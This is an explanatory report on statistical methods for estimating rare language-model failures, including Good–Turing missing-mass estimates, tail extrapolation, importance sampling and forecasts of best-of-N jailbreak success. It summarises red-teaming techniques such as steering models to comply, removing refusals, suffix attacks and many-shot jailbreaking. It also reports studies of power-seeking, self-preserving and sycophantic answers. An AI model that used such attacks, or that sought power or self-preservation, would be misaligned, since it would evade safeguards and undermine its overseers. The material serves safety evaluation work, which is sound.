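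*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that more testing can reduce an assessor's confidence if the prior evidence is weak, the tests may be correlated, and the assessor adopts the most conservative belief that the evidence allows. A long run of successes could mean that the system is reliable or that the tests were all much alike, and the assessor has no grounds for ruling out the second explanation.

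Releasing an assistant in stages can limit the damage while confidence is still low. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a version called confidence bootstrapping, in which safe operation on a small scale gradually supports stronger predictions. The formula for the ignorant observer gives a 91% chance that n clean queries will be followed by another n/10 clean ones. A staged release gives developers a chance to notice a failure when the assistant has a few thousand users instead of hundreds of millions, but it doesn't make a failure less likely over the first billion queries.

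Later writers often credited Littlewood and Strigini with a fixed lower limit on the failure probability anyone can demonstrate, such as one in 10,000. In 2011 they replied that they had never proposed one, and that it would be absurd to apply the same limit to every system. The limit depends on the system, the evidence about it and how much testing someone can pay for.

### Kinds that have not appeared

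Most tests of language models find some failures, which developers sort into kinds. The rule of three cannot bound the total probability of the kinds that did not turn up, even though each has zero cases in the sample, because the sample itself determines which kinds those are. Suppose there are a million kinds of event, each with a probability of one in a million. A sample of 100,000 can contain at most a tenth of them, so the unseen kinds have a total probability of at least 90%.

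The rule does work if the developers list the kinds of failure before the test and the grader can recognise a failure that fits none of them. "Any failure not on the list" is then a single event chosen in advance, and if it never occurs in n answers, its probability is at most about 3/n with 95% confidence.

Without such a list, the quantity of interest is the missing mass U, the sum of the probabilities pᵢ of all kinds i that did not appear in the sample. The mathematician I. J. Good published a way to estimate it in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing.

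The Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass is the fraction of observations in the sample that would have surprised us, given the others. An observation counts as a surprise if its kind does not appear among the other n − 1, which happens when that kind appeared exactly once in the full sample. If s kinds appeared exactly once, then s of the n observations would have been surprises, and the estimate is s/n.

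A short calculation shows that this is right on average. Kind i appears exactly once with probability n pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹. Adding this up over all kinds and dividing by n gives

E[s/n] = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹.

The factor (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹ is the chance that kind i is absent from n − 1 observations, so the right-hand side is the average missing mass of a sample with one fewer observation. That one observation makes little difference, and *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (Rajaraman, Thangaraj and Suresh, 2017) cites a result that the average error of the estimate is at most 1/n.

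Suppose the developers grade 100,000 answers and find 50 failures of 12 kinds, and 4 of those kinds appear only once. They count all acceptable answers as one more kind, which they have already seen, so any new kind must be a failure. The estimated probability that the next answer is a failure of an unseen kind is then 4/100,000, or about 40,000 such failures a day for the invented assistant. Since 4 of the 50 failures were the only one of their kind, about 8% of further failures should be of a new kind.

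### An estimate is not a guarantee

The figure of 4 per 100,000 has no margin of error attached. Rajaraman and colleagues show that for the least favourable distribution, the average squared error of the estimate is roughly 0.61/n. With 100,000 answers, the typical error is then about 250 per 100,000, some 60 times the estimate itself. The error is probably much smaller when nearly all answers are harmless. If two of the 12 kinds appeared exactly twice, the main terms of the paper's error formula give a typical error of about 3 per 100,000, which is still almost as large as the estimate. The formula also leaves out smaller terms that might matter for failures this rare.

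Mathematicians have also proved guarantees that hold for every possible distribution. Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, collect several of these. One inequality limits how far the missing mass can rise above its own average:

P(U ≥ E[U] + ε) ≤ exp(−ε²n).

Setting the right-hand side to 5% with n = 100,000 gives ε = 0.0055, or 0.55 percentage points. This is a distance from an average that the developers don't know. They can calculate the Good–Turing estimate, but the gap between it and the missing mass has a 95% limit of about 1.6 percentage points. That limit allows up to about 1,600 failures of unseen kinds per 100,000 answers, whereas the whole test found 50 failures of any kind.

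Failures of unseen kinds are still failures, so their rate cannot exceed the total failure rate, which can be bounded without any theory of missing mass. An exact calculation like the one behind the rule of three, but for 50 failures instead of none, gives a 95% upper bound of about 63 per 100,000 on the total rate. This bound includes the unseen kinds if the grader would recognise them. It is about 25 times tighter than the general guarantee, which has to allow for samples in which nearly every observation is new. A developer who needs a guarantee should therefore use the bound of 63 per 100,000 and treat the 4 per 100,000 as a rough indication of how much of the total is still unfamiliar.

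Kalai and Vempala instead use the Good–Turing estimate to predict a known failure from a model's training data. They consider arbitrary facts, such as what someone ate for lunch last Tuesday, which a model can't work out from general rules. If half of such facts in the training data appear exactly once, about half of such facts in future text will be new to the model. Under some further conditions, a model whose probabilities match real frequencies will then invent about half of its statements of this type. This is a lower limit on failures instead of an upper one, and it applies to a model fresh from pre-training. Later training can reduce the inventions while making the model's probabilities match real frequencies less closely.

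### From fuzzing to users

Software testers have used the same estimate to decide when to stop looking for bugs. One testing method, fuzzing, feeds software huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. In a 2018 paper that treats bugs like undiscovered species, Marcel Böhme used s/n to judge the remaining risk that a fuzzing campaign had missed something. But the estimate applies to the fuzzer's next input, which may look nothing like what people type.

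Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, propose counting encounters by real users instead. They treat each beta tester's encounter with a defect as an observation and each distinct defect as a kind. They use the share of encounters that involve a defect seen only once as an upper bound on the chance that a user will meet an undiscovered defect. The method needs no separate model of how people use the software, because defects on commonly used paths appear more often in the data.

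They justify the bound by assuming that every defect seen only once came from an endless supply of extremely rare defects. Some are actually more common defects that happened to appear once, so the assumption should push the estimate up. This makes s/n at least as large as the true missing mass on average. But the word "bound" suggests that the estimate will rarely be too low in any particular test, and their own simulation shows otherwise. It compared the estimate with the true missing mass in many random samples from a program with 20 equally common defects.

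| Encounters in the sample | Average estimate | Average true missing mass | Samples in which the estimate was high enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 29.3% | 27.7% | 53% |
| 50 | 8.1% | 7.7% | 57% |
| 100 | 0.63% | 0.59% | 89% |
| 200 | 0.00% | 0.00% | 100% |

With 25 encounters, the supposed 95% upper bound was too low in 47% of samples, when it should be too low in at most 5%.

The 89% in the third row makes the estimate look more reliable than it is, because in about 89% of samples of 100 encounters, all 20 defects had already appeared. The true missing mass in those samples was zero, so any estimate was high enough. In the other 11%, at least one defect with a probability of 5% was still missing. An estimate of 5% would require five defects seen exactly once, but the average number was below one, so the estimate was too low in nearly all of these samples.

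The estimate is zero whenever every observed kind has appeared at least twice, and also after a clean test, when the rule of three would still give 3/n. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas acknowledge that the estimate is noisy and say that developers could add a margin for sampling error, using inequalities like those that gave the margin of 1.6 percentage points in the example above. For a rare failure, that margin would be far larger than the estimate.

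The other condition is easier for AI companies to meet. Public bug archives are unsuitable because people usually report a defect once, however many users run into it. An AI company with access to its users' conversations can count every encounter that its grader recognises. The estimate still applies only to the software as tested, because a later repair can expose failures that the original defect had hidden.

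### Why more data does not settle it

No formula can remove the noise in general, according to a theorem by Mossel and Ohannessian (2019) that Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas cite. Nobody can consistently estimate the missing mass without assumptions about the probabilities of rare kinds. The theorem is about relative error, meaning whether the estimate comes within, say, 10% of the true value. It doesn't contradict the shrinking error that Rajaraman and colleagues found, because they measured absolute error, which shrinks as the sample grows, and the missing mass shrinks too.

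A simple comparison illustrates the difficulty, though it isn't a proof. Suppose two assistants behave identically, except that the second has an extra kind of failure that occurs in one in ten million answers on average. A test of 100,000 answers will very probably miss it, and any formula applied to the test results will then give the same value for both assistants. A test of a hundred million answers would very likely expose this failure, but the same argument would then apply to a failure with a probability of one in ten billion.

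An assumption about the tail avoids this problem. One option is to limit what the unseen part can contain, as Williams and colleagues did by assuming that there were at most ten novel kinds of misalignment. Another is to assume that rare failures follow a regular curve, so that frequent failures provide some evidence about the rest. Forecasts of very rare failures need an assumption of this second type. It can be wrong, and there is no data for the part of the curve that matters most.

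Experience with conventional software suggests that a system can have many faults that very rarely cause errors. Littlewood and Strigini mention a study of several large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once every 5,000 years of running time.

### What breaks for language models

All the calculations about kinds depend on how the developers sort their failures, and for language models that choice is partly arbitrary. If the developers in the example merge their 12 kinds of failure into five broad ones, each with at least two cases, the Good–Turing estimate is zero. If they treat every wording as its own kind, all 50 failures are unique and the estimate for the same model and test is 50 per 100,000. Biologists can also disagree about species, but a population of beetles usually limits how far they can disagree. The plain bound of 63 per 100,000 avoids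 this problem because the developers only have to decide whether each answer is a failure.

Changes in use affect every figure, including the plain bound. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a program's reliability is specific to its environment, and that engineers cannot convert a figure for one environment into a figure for another. Suppose a new type of task grows to 1% of the assistant's traffic. The test included no such tasks, so in the worst case the assistant fails at all of them. The guaranteed limit then rises from 63 to about 1,060 failures per 100,000 answers. This worst case is unlikely, but ruling it out requires new evidence.

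The statistics also assume that queries arrive independently of the model's weaknesses. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) estimates a language model's operational risk by multiplying its measured failure rate by the number of queries, and explicitly excludes adaptive and adversarial behaviour from this calculation. Kalai and Vempala note that for any language model, one can imagine a distribution consisting entirely of its worst prompt. If that prompt makes up one in a trillion ordinary queries, a test with three billion clean answers probably did not include it, but a person who discovers it can send it a thousand times in an afternoon.

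Finally, the missing mass measures how often new kinds of failure occur, not how much harm they do. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas point out that a crash on the sign-in screen counts the same as a cosmetic glitch that affects equally many users, and they suggest weighting defects by severity. But nobody can assign a weight to a kind of failure that hasn't happened yet. The 40,000 unseen-kind failures a day in the example might all be clumsy phrases or wrong date formats. A failure that gives someone working instructions for a dangerous pathogen could have a probability of one in ten billion. It would add almost nothing to the missing mass, yet the assistant would produce it about once every ten days.

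## Can very rare failures be forecast from small tests?

Developers can assess the risk of a dangerous failure before it appears if they can name the failure in advance. For example, a model that refuses a request a thousand times may still have a small chance of complying. Researchers have found ways to estimate that chance and to forecast how the risk grows with the number of queries. So far they have tested these methods only on small models or over modest increases in scale.

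### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

Suppose developers have 1,000 queries that ask how to make a certain poison, and the model refuses them all. A count of failures doesn't distinguish between the queries, but their elicitation probabilities differ. Most might be below one in a million, while the highest is one in a hundred. Jones and colleagues use the highest probabilities in the sample to forecast the highest elicitation probability among a much larger number of queries.

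They measure each query's elicitation probability p and convert it to a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p).

A higher probability gives a higher score. For example, p = 0.001 gives −1.93, p = 0.01 gives −1.53, and p = 0.5 gives 0.37. They take the ten highest scores and find the survival probability S(ψ) for each, which is the share of queries with a higher score. They then fit a straight line to these ten points:

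ln S(ψ) = aψ + b.

The slope a is negative because fewer queries reach the higher scores.

Let Q be the score that only one query in n exceeds. By definition S(Q) = 1/n, so

ln(1/n) = aQ + b, which gives Q = −(ln n + b)/a.

The paper prints this solution with the sign of b reversed, apparently by mistake. Converting the score back to a probability gives

−ln p = e^(b/a) × n^(1/a).

Since a is negative, −ln p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the riskiest 1% of test queries have a p of at least 0.001, and the riskiest 0.1% have a p of at least 0.01. Then −ln p falls by a third, from 6.91 to 4.61, and along the line it falls by a third again with each further tenfold increase in queries.

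| Number of queries | −ln p | Elicitation probability of the worst query |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.91 | 0.001 (measured) |
| 1,000 | 4.61 | 0.01 (measured) |
| 10,000 | 3.07 | 0.05 (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 2.05 | 0.13 (forecast) |

The worst of 100,000 such queries should therefore get a harmful answer about one time in eight. If the sign were used as printed, the last forecast would be 99%.

The same line can also be used to forecast the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds some threshold. In the example, about one query in 47 million would produce the failure more often than not. The line also gives a forecast of the chance of at least one failure if the model answers each query once. That chance can be high even if no single query is very risky, because small risks add up over many queries.

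The line may not be straight. According to extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, these values follow one of three patterns under fairly general conditions. Only one of them, the Gumbel distribution, gives a straight line here. Jones and colleagues expect this pattern by analogy with pre-training, in which the logarithm of the loss falls along a straight line as the logarithm of computing power rises. Like pre-training, picking the worst of more and more queries is a kind of optimization, so it might behave similarly. This analogy is a reason to try the method, but it does not prove that the line will be straight.

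A straight line also implies that the worst query's elicitation probability approaches 100% as the number of queries grows. If no wording could push a model's probability above, for example, 5%, the forecasts would eventually be too high.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests about ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological agents. They usually fitted the line to between 100 and 1,000 queries and made forecasts for 10,000 or more. In most of these tests, p was the probability that the model would write one particular sentence of harmful instructions, which takes only one run of the model to calculate. They compared the method's forecasts with those of a log-normal method, which fits a bell curve to the scores of all the test queries instead of only the top ten.

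| Forecast | Typical error of the tail fit | Typical error of the log-normal method |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the worst query | Factor of 50 | Factor of 250 |
| Share of queries above a threshold | Factor of 6 to 7 | Factor of 2,000 to 11,000 |
| Chance of at least one failure | Factor of 20 | Factor of 300 |

The log-normal method's forecasts of the share of queries above a threshold got worse with more test queries. Most queries carry almost no risk, and an accurate description of them is little help in predicting the few risky ones.

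The tail fit's forecast for the worst query was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Its average error was a factor of 50, so the other 28% of forecasts must have been off by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. The tail fit's forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal method. Forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were more accurate, with 86% within a factor of ten.

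Some of the error comes from chance in the choice of test queries, because only ten of them determine the line. When Jones and colleagues averaged their forecasts over many random test sets, the error in forecasting the share of queries above a threshold fell from a factor of about 6 to about 2.4, but a developer with a single test set can't average this way.

The probability of one fixed sentence is also a stand-in for the real risk, because a model can give the same instructions in many other words. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues therefore sampled 100 to 500 answers per query and counted every answer that contained a key term. Their forecasts for the worst query were typically off by a factor of 1.5, compared with 3 for a forecast that repeated the highest value in the test. When the highest probability was below 50% in the test but above 50% in the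 larger set, the forecasts predicted this 75% of the time. However, this task was easier, because the larger sets had at most 10,000 queries and the probabilities were high enough to show up in a few hundred samples.

The method also worked for a different type of failure. Jones and colleagues wrote 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that developers give a model, and forecast how likely Claude 3.5 Sonnet would be to choose a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to a multiple-choice question under the worst of them. The average error was 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the log-normal method. The errors rose to 14 and 18 points, respectively, when no prompt in the test had pushed the probability above 50%, which is when a developer would most need a forecast. A model's choice between two written options also may not match what it would do as an agent.

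All these forecasts assume that later queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, so they don't cover adaptive adversaries or users who find new uses for a model. They also covered at most a thousandfold increase in queries. Jones and colleagues compare their method to predicting the temperature deep in a lake from measurements at several shallow depths. That prediction would be wrong if the temperature dropped abruptly below the deepest measurement, as it does at a certain layer in many lakes.

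### Making a rare failure common

The tail fit needs an elicitation probability for each query, and small probabilities are expensive to measure. If a query produces a harmful answer once in 10,000 samples, testers need about 100,000 samples to see ten cases. Importance sampling is a standard way to reduce this cost. Testers draw samples from a second source, called the proposal, that produces the failure much more often. They then multiply each failure x by a weight,

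w(x) = P_target(x) / P_proposal(x),

to correct for having made it common, and average over all samples.

Suppose a model gives a particular harmful answer once in 10,000 samples, and an altered version gives it half the time. Each occurrence of the answer in the altered version's samples then gets a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. If 250 of 500 samples from the altered version contain the answer, the estimated rate for the original model is 250 × 0.0002 ÷ 500, or one in 10,000. Sampling the original model 500 times would probably not have produced the answer at all.

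The method can give very inaccurate estimates if the altered version fails in different ways from the original. Suppose the original gives harmful answer A nine times in 100,000 and harmful answer B once in 100,000, while the altered version gives B half the time and A only once in 100,000. A test of 500 samples from the altered version will almost certainly contain no A, and its estimate of one in 100,000 will be ten times too low. About one test in 200 will contain an A, with a weight of 9, and give an estimate of nearly 2%, which is about 180 times too high. The estimates are correct on average, but nearly every test understates the risk.

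*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studies a simplified version of the problem in language models, estimating what share of random inputs would make a model choose a particular next token. Wu and Hilton used three tiny models, with one, two and four layers, and target tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs. They limited each estimation method to 65,536 runs, too few for random sampling to be of much use.

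One importance sampling method sampled tokens that make the rare output more likely more often, treating each position in the input separately. Another changed one token at a time and accounted for interactions between tokens. The first method did better on the smaller models and the second on the larger ones, probably because interactions between tokens matter more in larger models.

### Estimating without finding an example

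Importance sampling still has to find some inputs that cause the failure. Wu and Hilton also tried activation extrapolation, which doesn't need any. Testers record the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs, fit a distribution to it, and calculate how often that distribution would produce the failure.

Their best version, quadratic logit decomposition, splits each recorded state into two uncorrelated parts. Suppose a failure requires both parts to be unusual, and each is unusual in one input out of 10,000. A sample of 65,536 inputs will contain six or seven cases of each but probably none of both together. The method combines every first part with every second part to make about 4.3 billion artificial states, of which roughly one in 100 million produces the failure. This estimate is correct if the two parts are independent, but too low if they tend to be unusual together.

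In Wu and Hilton's tests, importance sampling beat activation extrapolation, and both beat random sampling. But importance sampling would fail on one of their examples, a model that computes SHA-256. This function scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen output, yet one can estimate that output's probability by treating the function as random. Wu and Hilton remain interested in activation extrapolation for cases where a failure exists but a search can't find it.

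Which method looks best also depends on how testers score the errors. Wu and Hilton used a measure called Itakura–Saito loss. For a true probability r and an estimate e, it equals

r/e − ln(r/e) − 1.

An estimate that is ten times too low scores 6.7, while one that is ten times too high scores only 1.4. An estimate of zero has no finite score, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities. Developers testing a real model couldn't make this adjustment, because they wouldn't know the true probabilities.

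In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) introduced a score for probability estimates that stays finite when an estimate is zero and lets testers choose how heavily to penalize underestimates. On Wu and Hilton's test problems, they found that importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens because none of the inputs it sampled produced them. Quadratic logit decomposition tended to overestimate probabilities, especially for the rarest tokens.

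Parulekar and Liu also proposed a method that estimates the probability of a rare event in stages. It starts with a population of simulated internal states and sets a threshold that some of them pass. It discards the rest, makes slightly altered copies of those that passed, and repeats the process with a higher threshold. If half the states pass at each of 20 thresholds, the estimated probability is 0.5²⁰, or about one in a million.

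When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, this method did better than quadratic logit decomposition on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly the same on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more, quadratic logit decomposition did better because its errors were usually overestimates. A method that tends to overestimate may well be preferable for decisions about catastrophic failures, but only up to a point, since always estimating 100% would also avoid underestimates.

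Both methods that work on internal activity can also generate states that no text would produce. The true values in these comparisons are uncertain for the rarest tokens, because 4.3 billion inputs contain only about four cases of an event with a probability of one in a billion. Parulekar and Liu describe their method as a diagnostic tool and do not claim it can certify a model as safe.

### Whole answers from less safe models

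A single token is rarely a failure in itself. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) applied importance sampling to complete answers. They first compared testing one answer per request with testing many. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely token, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74.0% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. For Qwen2.5-7B, the corresponding figures were 1.6% and 63.9%, so two models that look equally safe in a short test can differ in a longer one.

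These counts are sensitive to the grader's mistakes. If a grader wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, a request with 10,000 harmless answers would have a 63% chance of being counted as unsafe. Only 17.9% of requests were counted as unsafe for another model, Olmo-3-7B, so the grader cannot have made mistakes that often on every model. Still, when failures are very rare, even a small false-alarm rate can exceed the failure rate testers want to measure.

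To make harmful answers more common, Angell and colleagues calculated the average difference between the model's internal activity on safe and unsafe examples. Adding this difference to the activity while the model writes makes the model more likely to comply. They also adjusted how much of the difference to add, how far to mix the steered model's probabilities with the original model's, and when to switch back to the original model during an answer. They chose these settings using a tenth of the requests, then applied them to all requests.

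The estimates matched those from direct sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For example, 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of about one in 10,000. The method also worked for sycophancy and invented facts, and it helped most when the behaviour was rare.

However, the check used a sample of only 10,000 answers. If the true probability is one in 10,000, the sample has a 37% chance of containing no harmful answer. Angell and colleagues excluded requests with no harmful answers from the comparison. The evidence therefore supports estimates down to about one in 10,000 but provides little basis for judging smaller ones.

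Angell and colleagues also found that small changes in wording can greatly change the estimated risk. They had another model, Grok-3, reword each request in 25 ways. For a request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer was five in a trillion. For a version that used the word "belittle", it was 1.5 in a thousand, or 300 million times as high. The first figure could be far too low, as in the example with answers A and B, which would exaggerate the difference. But Angell and colleagues confirmed by direct sampling that the riskiest rewordings produced harmful answers sooner, so a test with one wording per request can miss much of the risk.

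Like Jones and colleagues, they also forecast the risk of the worst query in a larger set, but they used the probability of any harmful answer instead of the probability of a fixed sentence. Using 30% of the reworded requests, they accurately predicted the worst risks in the other 70%. But they split the requests at random, so rewordings of the same request probably ended up in both groups, which would make this an easier test than forecasting risks for requests on new subjects.

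Pernice and Aranguri also use a less safe model, but they measure the failure rate at several points between it and the original. Their method, logit path extrapolation, mixes the two models' logits at each token:

logits_mixed = t × logits_original + (1 − t) × logits_unsafe.

Here t stays between 0, where the mixture is the less safe model, and 1, where it is the original. Model diff amplification uses similar arithmetic, but to exaggerate a difference. Pernice and Aranguri found that the logarithm of the failure rate fell along a roughly straight line as t rose, as long as the rate was below 50%. They measure the rate at values of t where failures are common enough to count, then extend the line to t = 1. For instance, if the rate is 10% at t = 0.6 and 1% at t = 0.7, it falls tenfold with each step of 0.1 and should reach one in 100,000 at t = 1.

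Researchers tested logit path extrapolation on Qwen 3 4B and a version modified to remove its tendency to refuse. From 200 harmful requests, they selected those that the model refused 100 times in a row, then checked whether it ever complied in 100,000 attempts. Logit path extrapolation separated the requests that the model complied with at least once from those it always refused as well as direct sampling did, with up to 30 times fewer samples.

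This shows that the method can rank requests by risk, but not that its probabilities are correct, because the ranking would be the same if every estimate were 100 times too high. The method also did better than importance sampling, but Pernice and Aranguri sampled directly from the altered model, without the adjustments that Angell and colleagues made to improve their sampling. It is not yet known whether the straight line holds for other models and behaviours.

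Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, use no second model. They start many answers with the original model and, at intervals, shift their sampling towards the unfinished answers that seem most likely to end in the failure, using the model's internal activity as a guide. A perfect guide would give the exact chance that each unfinished answer ends in the failure. But *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that, before the first token, this chance is the probability the testers are trying to estimate. A practical guide therefore has to approximate the chance well enough to reduce the number of samples needed.

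### Attackers who keep trying

An attacker can ask for a harmful answer many times. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) forecast how many requests in a test set will succeed if an attacker tries each one N times. Their method, SABER, assumes that the chance of success per attempt varies between requests according to a Beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1 and can take many shapes.

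A request is likely to withstand N attempts only if its chance of success is below roughly 1/N. Under a Beta distribution, the share of such requests shrinks in proportion to N^(−α) when N is large, where α is a number that the researchers estimate from the test. If the attacker has succeeded with a share A_n of the requests after n attempts at each, the forecast for N attempts is

A_N ≈ 1 − (1 − A_n)(n/N)^α.

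For example, suppose an attacker has succeeded with 80% of requests after 100 attempts, and α is 0.4. After 1,000 attempts, the share of requests that still fail should shrink from 20% by a factor of 10^0.4, or about 2.5, to 8%, so the forecast success rate is 92%.

Feng and colleagues tested this on 159 harmful requests with three automated attackers, two target models and two graders. They used 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate after 1,000 attempts, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. A simpler method assumed that each request's observed success rate was its true rate, so if all 100 attempts failed, it predicted that every later attempt would fail too. Its average error was 12.04 points.

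The number of attempts can also change which attack looks more dangerous. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that randomly altered letters succeeded less often on the first attempt than one that added trained suffixes, but more often by the fifteenth.

This is good evidence that SABER can forecast across a tenfold increase in attempts, but the successes were far from rare. The true success rates after 1,000 attempts ranged from 72% to 100%, which leaves little room for large errors near the top. Nine of the 12 forecasts were too low, though usually by only a few percentage points. SABER assumes that attempts at the same request are independent, so it covers an attacker who keeps trying but not one who learns from each refusal. Feng and colleagues caution that α describes a particular attacker, model, grader and set of requests, and may change if any of them does.

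### What each method needs

An outside auditor who can only send queries to a model could use SABER, or the tail fit with repeated sampling. The other methods in the table require access to the model's internals or its token probabilities.

| Method | What testers need | How it tends to go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Tail fit | Elicitation probabilities for at least 100 or so queries like those in later use | Ten queries determine the forecast, and the line may bend |
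| Importance sampling | A source of samples that fails more often, and exact probabilities under both sources | Usually too low, sometimes zero, if it misses the main way of failing |
| Quadratic logit decomposition | The model's internal activity on ordinary inputs | Often too high for the rarest outputs |
| Logit path extrapolation | A less safe model and the logits of both | The line may bend, and nobody has shown that the rates are accurate |
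| SABER | About 100 attempts per request by a chosen attacker | Usually slightly low, and blind to attackers who adapt |

Testers could combine some of these methods, for example by using importance sampling to measure each query's elicitation probability and then fitting the tail to the results. But if importance sampling missed the main way of failing on the riskiest queries, the fitted line would start too low, and that error would carry over to every forecast.

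### The failure must have a name

All of these methods require testers to define the failure before they begin. Wu and Hilton choose a token, Jones and colleagues choose a sentence or key term, and the others use a grader to classify answers as harmful or not. The methods can therefore estimate the rate of a known kind of failure that has not yet occurred in testing, but not the missing mass.

A very broad definition of failure, such as "any answer that breaks one of the developer's rules", might let the grader recognize an unfamiliar failure, but the samples would still come from a model altered to produce familiar ones. For example, removing a model's tendency to refuse makes it more likely to explain how to build a weapon, but there is no reason to expect that it also makes the model more likely to fake a web search. Importance sampling could therefore easily miss that failure.

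A broad definition wouldn't make the tail fit reliable either. If one query in ten million contains a phrase that makes the model fail every time, a small test will almost certainly miss it. The ten highest scores may then fall on a perfectly straight line that doesn't reflect this failure.

Wu and Hilton suggest testing a model on a distribution that gives every possible input some chance of appearing. If testers could estimate very small probabilities on such a distribution, they might detect a model that behaves well in tests but would do something catastrophic in use. But they would need to define the catastrophe so strictly that the model could not cause it by accident.

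Before anyone had described calculator hacking, testers had no key term to search for and no examples they could use to build a model that did it more often.

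## Under what conditions would fixing known failures bound the unknown ones?

Developers who keep finding and fixing failures may hope that the failures will eventually run out, including kinds that nobody has named. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) proves that this can happen and calculates how long it might take. The theorem doesn't require a list of the failures, but it requires strong assumptions about the undiscovered ones.

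### Discovery, repair and retention

The theorem describes a system that developers test and update in rounds. Majumdar and Chavan write about attacks, but the argument works for any finite set of inputs, N of which make the system fail. An input can be a whole conversation, including documents and tools. It counts as one of the N if its elicitation probability is above a chosen threshold, such as one in a thousand.

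The theorem has three conditions. In every round, testers must have at least probability ε of finding any given remaining failing input, whatever happened earlier. Before the next round, developers must repair every failure the testers found. Later updates must also satisfy retention, which means they must not cause failures on inputs that were repaired or that never failed.

The proof is short. A particular failing input survives one round with a probability of at most 1 − ε, because otherwise testers discover it and developers repair it for good. It survives t rounds with a probability of at most (1 − ε)ᵗ. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their chances, so for N failing inputs

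P(any failure remains after t rounds) ≤ N(1 − ε)ᵗ.

However small ε is, this bound approaches zero as t grows. To push it below δ, it is enough to run

t = ln(N/δ)/ε

rounds. For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05.

| Failing inputs (N) | Chance of discovery per round (ε) | Rounds needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01 | About 990 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 | About 1,700 |
| 1,000 | 0.000001 | About 9.9 million |
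| 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | About 17 million |

A thousand times as many failures would raise the number of rounds needed by only 70%, but making each failure 10,000 times less likely to be found would multiply it by 10,000. For the invented assistant, suppose each round is a monthly test of 100,000 queries and each of 1,000 failing inputs makes up one in ten million queries. The chance of finding a given failure in one round, ε, is then about 0.01, and the developers would need more than 80 years of testing.

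Developers rarely know N, but they don't need it if they know ε. If a failing input remained throughout 299 rounds with ε = 0.01, testers would have at most a 0.99²⁹⁹ chance, just under 5%, of finding nothing. This is the rule of three again, with rounds in place of answers. The developers would have to choose those rounds in advance, because a long enough search may include 299 rounds in a row where testers find nothing by luck.

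ε is hard to know because it must hold for the failures nobody has found. Those already found are a poor guide because testers tend to find the easy ones first. Majumdar and Chavan point out that making test attacks more diverse does not establish that ε holds for the rest either. If even one remaining failure is unrecognisable to the grader, its chance of discovery is zero and the theorem no longer applies.

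The conditions can be relaxed a little. If each repair works only half the time, and unsuccessful repairs do no damage, the number of rounds needed roughly doubles. The chance of discovering a failure can also decline from round to round, but not too fast. If the chance is 1/2 in the first round, then 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the probability that testers still haven't found the failure after n rounds is 1/(n + 1), which approaches zero. If the chances are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, testers have an even chance of never finding it.

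### Repairs that cover whole families

The number of failures matters more than the table suggests, because it limits how large ε can be. If a million failures remain and testers have a 1% chance of discovering each one in a given round, they will discover 10,000 on average in that round, so a team that can handle only ten reports per round can't meet this condition.

In the simplest case, testers try one input per round, drawn at random from the N failing ones. Then ε is 1/N, as in the last row of the table. Majumdar and Chavan show that the average time to fix everything is

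N × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N)

rounds, or about 14.4 million when N is a million.

However, one repair may remove many failures. Suppose the million inputs form 1,000 families of 1,000, and repairing any member repairs its whole family. The average falls to about 7,500 rounds, because N in the formula is now the number of families. In general, if testers have a chance ηᵢ per round of finding a member of family i, the probability that any failure remains after t rounds is at most the sum of (1 − ηᵢ)ᵗ over all families.

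The families that are hardest to find determine how long testing and repair take. If one of the million failures belonged to no larger family, testers would need a million rounds on average just to find it. A family here is a set of failures that a single repair removes, and it may not match a category on the developers' list. For example, developers might list all invented search results under one heading, but one repair won't necessarily stop them all.

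### When new failures keep arriving

The set of possible failures also grows as developers extend a product. Majumdar and Chavan's main example is the maximum length of text a model can accept. Raising it allows attacks that did not fit before, such as many-shot jailbreaking, in which an attacker fills a long prompt with examples that steer the model towards behaviour it should refuse.

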